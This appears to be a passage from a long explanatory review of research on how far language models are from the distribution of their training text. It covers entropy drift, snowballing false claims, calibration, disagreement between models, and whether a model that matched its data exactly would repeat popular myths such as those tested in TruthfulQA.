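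| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Reducing the drift to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much data at an exponent of −0.10 and about 2,000 times as much at −0.3. Large models therefore drift almost as much as small ones on prose, but on code they drift noticeably less. The newer families did better on all three datasets, perhaps because their developers changed the training text.

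The measurements fit the singleton argument fairly well, but three datasets are few, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, and the Wikipedia value is below 1. More seriously, the theory concerns the amount of data, while the experiment compares models by their number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that data and parameters grow in proportion, but all the Pythia models trained on the same text. The singleton argument alone therefore predicts that larger Pythia models will do no better than smaller ones, even on code. The measured exponents are useful even if this explanation is wrong.

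### The cost of stable text

Chatbots can nevertheless write long, coherent answers. One reason is that developers commonly lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. For a model that matches the data on the earlier 90-to-10 question, a temperature of 0.8 changes the probabilities to 94% and 6%. The entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.228 nats, but the loss on the data rises from 0.325 to 0.337, because B still occurs one time in ten.

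Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in their models. Lower temperatures reduced the drift but raised the loss, and models of different sizes needed about the same temperature to eliminate the drift. Instruction tuning also lowered the entropy and raised the loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. The changes that keep a chatbot's text coherent also move its distribution further from the data on average, so coherence over several pages is weak evidence that the base model matches the data.

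Braverman and colleagues had already shown that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts can correct the entropy without raising the loss. But doing so exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{1410}$ possible texts of 300 tokens.

Cao and colleagues replace this sum with a prediction of future entropy, which is how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token. Their procedure makes a token less likely if it would lead to unusually uncertain text, so it can suppress a rare token that derails the text and keep an equally rare one that is harmless. It starts at the last position and works backwards, choosing the strength of the correction at each step to minimise the loss. They prove that this brings the entropy close to the loss without raising the loss, and that the number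 of computing steps grows only polynomially.

The proof assumes that one can train predictors of future entropy that are accurate on new text. It also requires a separate predictor for each pair of position and vocabulary token, which means about 50 million predictors for 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a more practical version that looks a limited number of tokens ahead and checks only a few candidates at each step. An AI judge preferred its stories and summaries to those from standard methods, and the method also did better on mathematics problems.

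### Do false statements snowball?

A text can stay coherent while its statements become less accurate. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) claims that false statements build up faster in bigger models. Eleven post-trained models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, wrote biographies and other factual answers. The AI model Claude split each answer into separate claims, then checked most of them by web search and the rest against a fixed collection of web pages. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to its end.

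The paper reports the share at the start and the relative rise by the end, from which we can calculate the other columns. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions:

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
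| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

The relative rise in error rate over the answer is about 11 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, mostly because the biggest model starts with so few errors. In percentage points, the rise is largest at 4 billion parameters. The biggest model still has the lowest error rate at the end of the answer, so these figures don't support the paper's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable.

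A model that is wrong nearly every time can't get much worse in percentage points. The odds of an unsupported claim, meaning its probability divided by that of a supported one, have no such ceiling. Over an answer, these odds rose by a factor of 1.5 in the smallest model, 2.7 at 4 billion parameters, 2.2 at 14 billion and 3.1 at 32 billion. Accuracy declined faster in the larger models than in the smallest one, but with no steady trend above 4 billion parameters.

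The results are less reassuring for subjects that people had asked chatbots about in real conversations. The share of unsupported claims rose from 45% to 85% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 89% to 92% in the smallest, so the larger model's advantage had shrunk from 44 percentage points to 7 by the end.

Chakrabarti tested whether one false claim leads to another by comparing neighbouring claims in answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones. From the smallest model to the one with 8 billion parameters, the chance that a claim was unsupported fell from 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim, and from 74% to 29% after a supported one. The ratio between these chances rose from 1.08 to 1.71 because the second fell faster. Neighbouring claims may also both be wrong only because they concern the same obscure part of a subject.

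Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. When a model's predictions diverged sharply from a larger model's, the intervention lowered the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, whichever model rated them as more likely. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. It is the study's best evidence that the choice of tokens causes later errors, but the figures come from the best of several settings for each model, and the method requires the larger model's probabilities at every step.

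Another test applied the change only between two consecutive unsupported claims. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims, with 15 to 31 cases per setting. The test included only cases where the second claim was originally unsupported, so generating the text again without the change would also have turned some of them into supported claims. No person checked Claude's verdicts in any of these tests.

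Accuracy can fall over a long answer without early errors causing later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They then planted errors in the opening sentences, such as a wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the planted errors, with 91.2% of claims supported rather than 90.8%.

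Zhao and colleagues think the main cause is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Their evidence is that 400 words on a single part of someone's life were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than 400 words divided between two parts. This could also explain part of Chakrabarti's result, because a larger model has more well-known facts to put first, while a very small one has few to begin with. But a wrong birthday hardly affects the rest of a biography, so the planted errors are a weak test for answers in which later claims depend on earlier ones. The experiment also used only one model.

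Cao and colleagues studied the entropy of base models and didn't check any facts, so Chakrabarti's findings don't conflict with theirs. Rising entropy and false claims can also occur separately. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim, but half of that jump disappeared within one token, while the disagreement with a larger model took about three to five tokens to halve. The models kept writing confidently after a false claim, so a method that corrected the drift in entropy could leave many false claims in place.

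## How can closeness to an unknown distribution be tested?

LeBrun and colleagues could compare their models' probabilities with the true ones because another language model had generated the text. Most long contexts in ordinary text occur only once, so a tester usually has just one token drawn from the true conditional distribution for each context, like someone who has seen one toss of each of a million coins.

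Suppose that a million different yes-or-no questions occur once each, half of them followed by "yes" and half by "no". Both answers might be equally likely after every question, or each question might have one answer that every writer would give, with no pattern that helps to predict the answer to a new question. The text would look the same in both cases, and so would any new questions from the same source. A model that gives each answer 50% would have a loss of 0.693 nats either way, but its gap from the true distribution would be zero if both answers were equally likely and 0.693 nats if every answer was fixed. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result that nobody can tell from one answer per question how close a model is to the true distribution without assuming something about that distribution.

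Researchers therefore test closeness indirectly. They compare a model's probabilities with frequencies over many contexts, treat a larger model as though it were the true distribution, or measure how much separately trained models disagree.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To test this, researchers collect all the predictions to which the model gave about 70%, count how many came true, and do the same for other probabilities. A model that matched the true conditional distribution everywhere would pass, because the true probability would be about 70% in each of those contexts. But a model can also pass if its probabilities are right only on average across each group of predictions.

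In the earlier example of two equally common contexts, the true probability of answer A is 90% in one and 50% in the other, and a model that can't tell them apart gives A 70% in both. The model is perfectly calibrated, because A follows 70% of the time, but it is off by 20 percentage points in each context. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) that a model that ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated, since a token that makes up 5% of the text comes next 5% of the time.

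The average gap splits into a part that a calibration test can detect and a part that it can't. Write $c_q$ for the frequencies with which tokens actually follow when the model's prediction is $q$. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{average gap}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(c_q\,\|\,q)}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c_q)}_{\text{differences between contexts that the model misses}}.$$

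If the model gave A a probability of 80% in both contexts, its average gap would be 0.130 nats, of which 0.028 would be calibration error. Lowering that probability to 70% would remove the calibration error and leave the other 0.102 nats.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much calibration error real models have. They fitted corrections that used only a model's prediction and not the context, and checked how much these lowered the loss on other text. Across 45 public models, no correction lowered the loss by more than 0.34%. For the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the best one removed about 0.1%, while their estimate of the text's entropy implies that about 35% of this model's loss is avoidable. The model is thus almost perfectly calibrated and still far from the data. (A more flexible correction might find more calibration error, so these figures are lower bounds.)

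### Calibrated answers to questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, using base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It labelled the possible answers with letters and compared the probability the models assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

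Calibration depended heavily on the question format, and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Kadavath and colleagues also wouldn't expect good calibration if the model couldn't see the options first, because it might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They also trained each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones.

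These tests compare a model's probabilities with the correct answers, not with what people would have written. The two comparisons agree only if the text that follows such questions usually gives the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that a model that gives every option the same probability is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test, because with four options it gives each one 25%, and each is right 25% of the time.

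Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to free-text answers. They sampled several answers to each question and had another language model shorten each one, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They defined the model's confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

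Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why training on single tokens would produce this calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of its favoured answer to 60% in these cases, and raising the others in proportion, would cut the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training removes errors that a simple adjustment could fix, which is much weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model.

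Whether an adjustment is simple depends on when the model can make it. To give less probability to every answer that means Paris, the model has to change the probability of the answer's first token, before it has written the word. It can do this only if its internal state already indicates how likely it is to give each answer, though the state needn't indicate which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved weaker versions of these later steps, so the full explanation is a conjecture.

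According to the explanation, a base model should be well calibrated when it answers directly, but may not be when it writes out its reasoning first, because it can't predict its answer before working it out. Experiments on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, matched this prediction. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated either way.

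If this explanation is right, calibration is poor evidence of convergence. It requires only that no simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions, which can be true of a small model that gets most questions wrong. Miscalibration is more informative, because a model that matched the data in every context would be calibrated however we grouped its answers. But miscalibration on test questions could simply mean that the right answers differ from what people usually write.

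### Two answers to every question

Johnson and colleagues propose a method that can detect differences between contexts that a calibrated model misses, but it needs two independent answers to each question. They train a model to predict both answers, and let it see the first one when it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer helps if the model's probabilities are wrong, but not if they are already right, just as one toss of a fair coin doesn't help predict the next. They call this use of the first answer "cheating" and measure how much a model does it.

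In the example of the two contexts, both answers are A with probability $0.9^2$ in one context and $0.5^2$ in the other, which averages 0.53. A model that gives A 70% at first should therefore raise this to 0.53/0.7, or 75.7%, once it has seen that the first answer is A. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs of answers, then

$$q(A)\,\big[q(A\mid A)-q(A)\big]$$

is the average squared error of its original probability. Here this is 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04, the square of 0.2, and the model is indeed off by 20 percentage points in each context. An ordinary calibration test would have found nothing wrong.

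The method worked well on blurry images that many people had labelled. In a small artificial language, it reliably detected false statements, although the training data contained none. Pairs are harder to find in ordinary text because web pages rarely contain two independent continuations of the same long context, and a passage that occurs twice is often a copy. Testers could pay two people to answer each question, but this would measure how close the model is to those people's answers instead of to its training text.

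### A larger model as a stand-in

Ahdritz and colleagues treated a larger model as the true distribution. They picked tokens for which the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA had an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 2 to 3 bits, and then measured the 65-billion-parameter version's entropy in the same context. They attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to missing knowledge if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and to the language itself if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. For their main test they used Wikipedia articles from after the models' training data ended, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts every word in it with near certainty.

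They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the smaller model's internal activations alone. Given one token of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5). Ranking tokens by the smaller model's entropy gave an AUC of only 0.54. The classifier also worked on kinds of text it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.79 for computer code, 0.81 for European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 for a question-and-answer site. These tests included only tokens on which the larger model was either almost certain or as unsure as the smaller one. Including the other tokens lowered the accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to about 75%.

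A model with 7 billion parameters carries information about where a larger model would be more certain. This alone does not show that the classifier finds where the smaller model departs from the true distribution, because the larger model's lower loss shows only that it is closer to that distribution on average.

A might have a true probability of 90% in each of two equally common contexts. The smaller model gives A 80% in the first context and 50% in the second, and the larger model gives A 99.5% in the first and 90% in the second.

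| True probability of A | Smaller model | Its gap (nats) | Larger model | Its gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | 99.5% | 0.209 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 90% | 0 |
| Average | | 0.202 | | 0.105 |

The larger model's average gap is about half as large, but its prediction of 99.5% is much worse than the smaller model's 80%. A tester who trusted the larger model in this case would attribute all of the smaller model's uncertainty to missing knowledge, even though writers answer B one time in ten.

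The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain about it, and that uncertainty is mislabeled as part of the language itself. Ahdritz and colleagues compared models from the same family, with the same design and training data, so the models were more likely to miss the same facts.

They also tried a test similar to the one with pairs of answers. They showed the model a prompt followed by a possible next token, then repeated the prompt and checked how readily the model copied the token. More copying should indicate that the model lacks knowledge. The test gave an AUC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but was barely better than guessing for Pythia models. The suggested token came from the model's own predictions, so unlike a second writer's answer, it added no new information about the source.

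In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a different stand-in for the true distribution, the same model with the best possible prompt before every question. Searching for that prompt is infeasible, so they use the model's activations to estimate how far the model is from this ideal. This measure leaves out any error that the best prompt wouldn't correct.

### Visible and invisible error

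When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so models trained from different random seeds must agree if they have converged to the true distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues work out exactly how much of the average gap between the models and the true distribution such disagreement can reveal.

Suppose that A has a true probability of 90% and that two models give it 80% and 50%. We can pool their predictions by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives A 66.7%. The two models have an average gap of 0.2024 nats, and the pooled prediction has a gap of 0.1497. The difference of 0.0527 nats is the error that pooling removes. A tester can calculate it from the two predictions alone, without knowing that the true probability is 90%. In general,

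$$\text{average gap}=\underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{\text{gap of the pooled prediction}}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

If both models had given A 66.7%, their disagreement would have been zero, and each would still have had a gap of 0.1497 nats.

Whatever the true distribution is, the models' average gap is at least as large as their disagreement, because the pooled prediction can't have a negative gap. But disagreement sets no upper limit on that gap, because models can share any amount of error. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a group of models had plenty of data, but it varied too rapidly for them to fit. They all learned nearly the same wrong curve, so their disagreement indicated almost no uncertainty.

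Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 groups of public models, with 7 million to 671 billion parameters. In some groups the models differed only in their random seed, and in others they differed in their training data or design, such as pairs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, so the models were less likely to have trained on it. Because each group had only a few models, the researchers scaled up the measured disagreement to estimate the disagreement in a very large group.

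Both the avoidable loss and the disagreement fell roughly as power laws in the number of parameters. The exponents for the public models are:

| Models | Exponent for avoidable loss | Exponent for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.191 | 0.138 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.253 | 0.162 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.222 | 0.118 (paired with Qwen3) |
| Qwen3 | 0.247 | 0.118 (paired with Qwen2.5) |
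| Delphi | 0.313 | 0.200 |

Making a model ten times as large would leave 49% to 64% of its avoidable loss but 63% to 76% of the disagreement between models. Models become more alike as they grow, which convergence requires. But cutting the disagreement to a tenth would take 100,000 times as many parameters if it fell at the fastest of these rates, and about 300 million times as many at the slowest. Among the Pythia models, disagreement fell most slowly on the tokens hardest to predict.

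Avoidable loss falls faster than disagreement as models grow, so disagreement reveals a larger share of it in larger models. Even for the largest Delphi models, which have 9.7 billion parameters, the disagreement is 0.016 nats per byte and the estimated avoidable loss is 0.129, so the share is only about an eighth. Treating the disagreement as all of the avoidable loss would make these models seem about eight times closer to the data than they are.

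Agreement between models also depends on how much of their training they share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models and split some runs partway through, so that the copies saw the remaining data in different orders. Copies split halfway through disagreed about 63% less than fully separate runs did. They agreed more because of their shared training, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were closer to the data. Training models to disagree made more of the error visible, but mostly by making each model worse.

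### How much depends on the floor

Measuring the total gap, unlike measuring disagreement, requires the entropy of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the entropy by fitting a curve with a constant floor to 28 groups of models from five families. The best fit put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, and floors between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted nearly as well. Because a model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, they then lowered the top of this range to 0.334, the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

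The smallest Delphi models have an average loss of 0.665 nats per byte and a disagreement of 0.031, and the largest have a loss of 0.446 and a disagreement of 0.016. Different floors lead to different conclusions from these measurements:

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Gap at 9.7 billion parameters | Visible share at 447 million parameters | Visible share at 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
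| 0 | 0.446 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.204 | 0.242 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.260 | 0.186 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 0.129 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 0.113 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share of the error that disagreement reveals grows with model size at every floor in the estimated range. It would shrink only if the floor were below about 0.20 for Delphi, or below 0.14 to 0.20 for the other public families. The finding that the share grows is therefore fairly safe, provided the range is right.

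The size of the remaining gap is much less certain. If the floor is 0.317 nats per byte, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.016 nats per byte above the entropy, or roughly 0.08 nats per token, since a Pythia token averages 4.7 bytes on this text. If the floor is 0.260, the gap is 0.074 nats per byte, or 0.35 nats per token, and more than a fifth of the model's loss is avoidable. If the floor is 0.334, the model already matches the data perfectly. The measurements are compatible with all three floors.

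Even this range covers only floors that fit one formula, which assumes the invisible error falls to zero as a power law. As with Hoffmann and colleagues' floor, the constant may include error that falls very slowly or never disappears, so the true entropy could be below 0.260.

In bits, the estimate is 0.46 per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. In two earlier fits to the Chinchilla training runs, the estimated loss of a perfect model was about 0.57 and 0.61 bits per character, and a character of English is nearly always one byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's measured loss of 0.48 bits per byte is lower than both. The texts and tokenizers differ, so this doesn't prove either fit wrong for Chinchilla's own training mixture.

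The projections to larger models are also uncertain because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues couldn't determine whether the whole avoidable loss follows a power law or only its invisible part does. Both versions predicted the measured losses about equally well. If the whole avoidable loss kept falling faster than the disagreement, the disagreement would eventually exceed the total that contains it, which is impossible. With separate power laws for the visible and invisible parts, the visible share at a trillion parameters would be 17% to 33%, depending on the model family. The range of floors widens this to between 10% and 42%, so most of the error would remain invisible.

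### Where the gap is large

An average is a poor guide to a particular question, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether disagreement is larger in the contexts where models do worst. They estimated the gap in each context by using a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution.

For the largest models tested in each of four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this estimated gap, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained only 10% to 27%. A linear probe of a model's activations, adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues, explained 10% in one family and did worse than always guessing the average in the other three. Estimating the gap is harder than separating clear cases, and the probe was trained on only about 1,150 contexts. Still, the result suggests that a high AUC in sorting tokens into two groups doesn't mean a probe can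 measure the size of a gap.

The stand-ins were far from perfect. Qwen2.5-72B, the reference for the Qwen models, had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte on the recent text, 0.078 above the central floor. Any error it shares with the smaller Qwen models is missing from their estimated gaps. Disagreement is a useful warning about particular contexts, but nobody has yet checked it against the true distribution of ordinary text.

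### Disagreement and the amount of data

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) studied how disagreement within a group of models changes with more training data, mostly using models that classify images. Some groups consisted of separately trained models, and others came from random changes to a single trained network. Disagreement usually fell as a power law, including when they trained the language model GPT-2 to add numbers modulo 97. They conclude that this kind of uncertainty typically isn't negligible even with large datasets.

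The exponents varied unpredictably with the design of the experiment. With one training method, disagreement between image models rose as the data grew. Disagreement fell as models grew in one type of network, but in another it stayed flat or rose, depending on how the team generated the different predictions. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model already trained on a great deal of text, disagreement stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that disagreement in their character-level models hardly changed with more data once each model had trained on about 25 bytes per parameter.

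Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such results describe only the visible part of the error, and one of Rosso and colleagues' own findings supports this. Rosso and colleagues split each group's uncertainty into the disagreement among its members and the average entropy of their predictions. They call the average entropy irreducible, but in several experiments it fell as the training data grew. More training data can't reduce the randomness of a fixed test set, so some of that entropy was probably error the models shared.

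## Would a model that matched its data exactly tell the truth?

Nobody can yet measure how far a leading model is from the distribution of its data. But even if a model matched that distribution exactly, giving every continuation its true probability in every context, whether its answers were correct would depend on what people had written and on how the software picked an answer.

If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular myth and 30% answer it correctly, a model that matched its data exactly would repeat the myth 70% of the time. If the software always picked the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random, the model would repeat the myth every time.

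Training pushes models towards this result. A small model that has learned nothing about the topic might give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 nats. Matching the data lowers the loss to 0.611 nats but also lowers the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 30%.

### How the context changes the answer

The 70% is an average over everyone who writes about the question, and the context usually gives some hint of who is writing. Suppose three quarters of the texts are casual posts, of which 90% repeat the myth, and one quarter are reference works, of which 10% do. Together they repeat it 70% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the reference works open in a formal, encyclopedic style, compared with 5% of the posts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text with a formal opening is a reference work is

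$$\frac{0.25\times0.8}{0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.05}=0.84.$$

The exact model therefore repeats the myth about 23% of the time after a formal opening and about 85% of the time after any other opening. A user can get better answers by writing the prompt in the style of a reference work. But even a prompt that made the model imitate only reference works couldn't bring the error rate below 10%, because reference works are wrong that often. And if every kind of author believed the myth, imitating a different kind wouldn't help.

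An undated essay, *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, argues that a model of a corpus containing both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat" will give either answer depending on the cue, and that scale won't resolve the contradiction. Restricting the corpus to science wouldn't fully resolve it either, since scientists disagree and theories replace one another. This is right about a model that matches its data exactly, but the essay's conclusion that language models will always "bullshit" is too strong, because users and developers can choose the cue.

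### Larger models and popular myths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was true but not informative. The first three result columns are the published scores for GPT-3, and the last follows from them:

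| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions they attempted, and 87% were also informative.

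The best-known finding is that larger models were less truthful. For GPT-3, the whole decline came from answers that were true only because they were uninformative, which fell from 23% to 2%. The larger versions gave informative answers more often, and at every size only about a fifth of informative answers were true.

A multiple-choice version of the test is better evidence that larger models favoured the myths, because it leaves no room for evasive answers. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the changed questions, so the wording of the originals doesn't explain the failures.

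Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly from about half of the set, which made the test harder for that model than for the others. The GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar trend, even though no questions were removed based on their answers. But nobody counted how often each myth appears in the training text, so although the results are consistent with imitation, they don't show that the models matched their data.

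The prompt mattered more than model size. Changing only the prompt moved the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 12.5% to 58.1%. The prompt that produced 58.1% encouraged truthful answers, but it raised the share that were both true and informative only from 18.2% to 21.4%. It mostly made the model avoid answering, so the result only weakly supports the idea that a good prompt selects better-informed authors.

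Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, their scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had. In 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that recent base models also seemed to improve with size, though they still did substantially worse than chatbots of similar general ability. The base models may have improved because they use context better, or because newer training text contains more pages that debunk these myths, including pages about TruthfulQA itself.

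High scores on the multiple-choice versions call for some caution. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that offers two similar answers. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, probably performs close to human level on it. But *judging by the cover* (2026) found that six surface features, such as an answer's length and number of negations, separate true answers from false ones in that version 68.9% of the time.

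### Failures that matching the data would fix

Larger models can score worse for reasons other than imitating people's mistakes. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

One winning task tests a form of argument that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion follows. Small models nearly always answered that it does, while larger ones nearly always answered that it doesn't. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned a human fallacy from their training text. However, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a general tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly. An exact model might too, if most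 arguments set out this formally were written by people who know some logic.

Another task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with the familiar "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. A model that matched its data would presumably favour "heavy", because someone who writes such an instruction and then follows it will write that word. The models gave too much weight to a common phrase in a context so rare that a large error there barely affects the loss.

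*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either recovered or stayed flat. A model that matched its data exactly would avoid failures like the one with the quote, but it would still repeat myths that most authors repeat.

### When errors scatter and truths agree

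A model that matches flawed data exactly can still answer correctly if the errors in the data vary. People who are right about something agree, while people who are wrong may make different errors. Suppose 40% of texts answer a question correctly and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve different errors. Each error then has a probability of 5%, so the correct answer is eight times as likely as any one of them. A model that matches these texts and always gives its most likely answer is right every time, even though most of the texts are wrong. If it instead samples answers in proportion to their probability, it is wrong 60% of the time.

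The argument fails when the errors agree too. Slips in arithmetic tend to scatter, but a superstition about mirrors has one standard form.

A stronger claim is that training itself favours the truth and gives correct answers more probability than their share of the data. By definition, a model that matches its data exactly can't do this, but a real model might if correct answers follow a rule that is easier to learn than a collection of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

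When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions, counting every error that could have occurred. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, it assigned them about 49%. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the figures were 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a consistent rule. When there were four different random errors for each correct solution, correct solutions got 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

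Correct solutions therefore had no advantage over consistently wrong ones, and the model usually picked the wrong ones when they were more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model picked the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it picked the false solution in 90%. A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication was an exception, since the model picked the correct solution over it in 56% of comparisons.

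Earlier tests exaggerated the preference for truth by comparing the correct solution with just one error. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and ten different errors 5% each, the correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model is only matching data in which half the solutions are wrong. The 86-million-parameter model scored 87% on this measure. Krestnikov relied on it in the first version of the paper to argue that models prefer true statements because they compress better. The current version withdraws that claim, because making a false rule longer to describe didn't strengthen the preference once all the possible errors were counted.

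Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. When one digit of the problem determined which error appeared, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the model had shifted towards the false answers or was only less confident in the correct one. The model still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular error chosen.

These models are small, and the evidence is mostly from mathematics. In that setting, the models' preference for correct solutions departs from the data. They give correct solutions 59% where the data give 50%, which adds about 0.016 nats to the gap between the models and the data. A model that converged fully would therefore lose the preference and be slightly less truthful.

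### What changes if all the data are true

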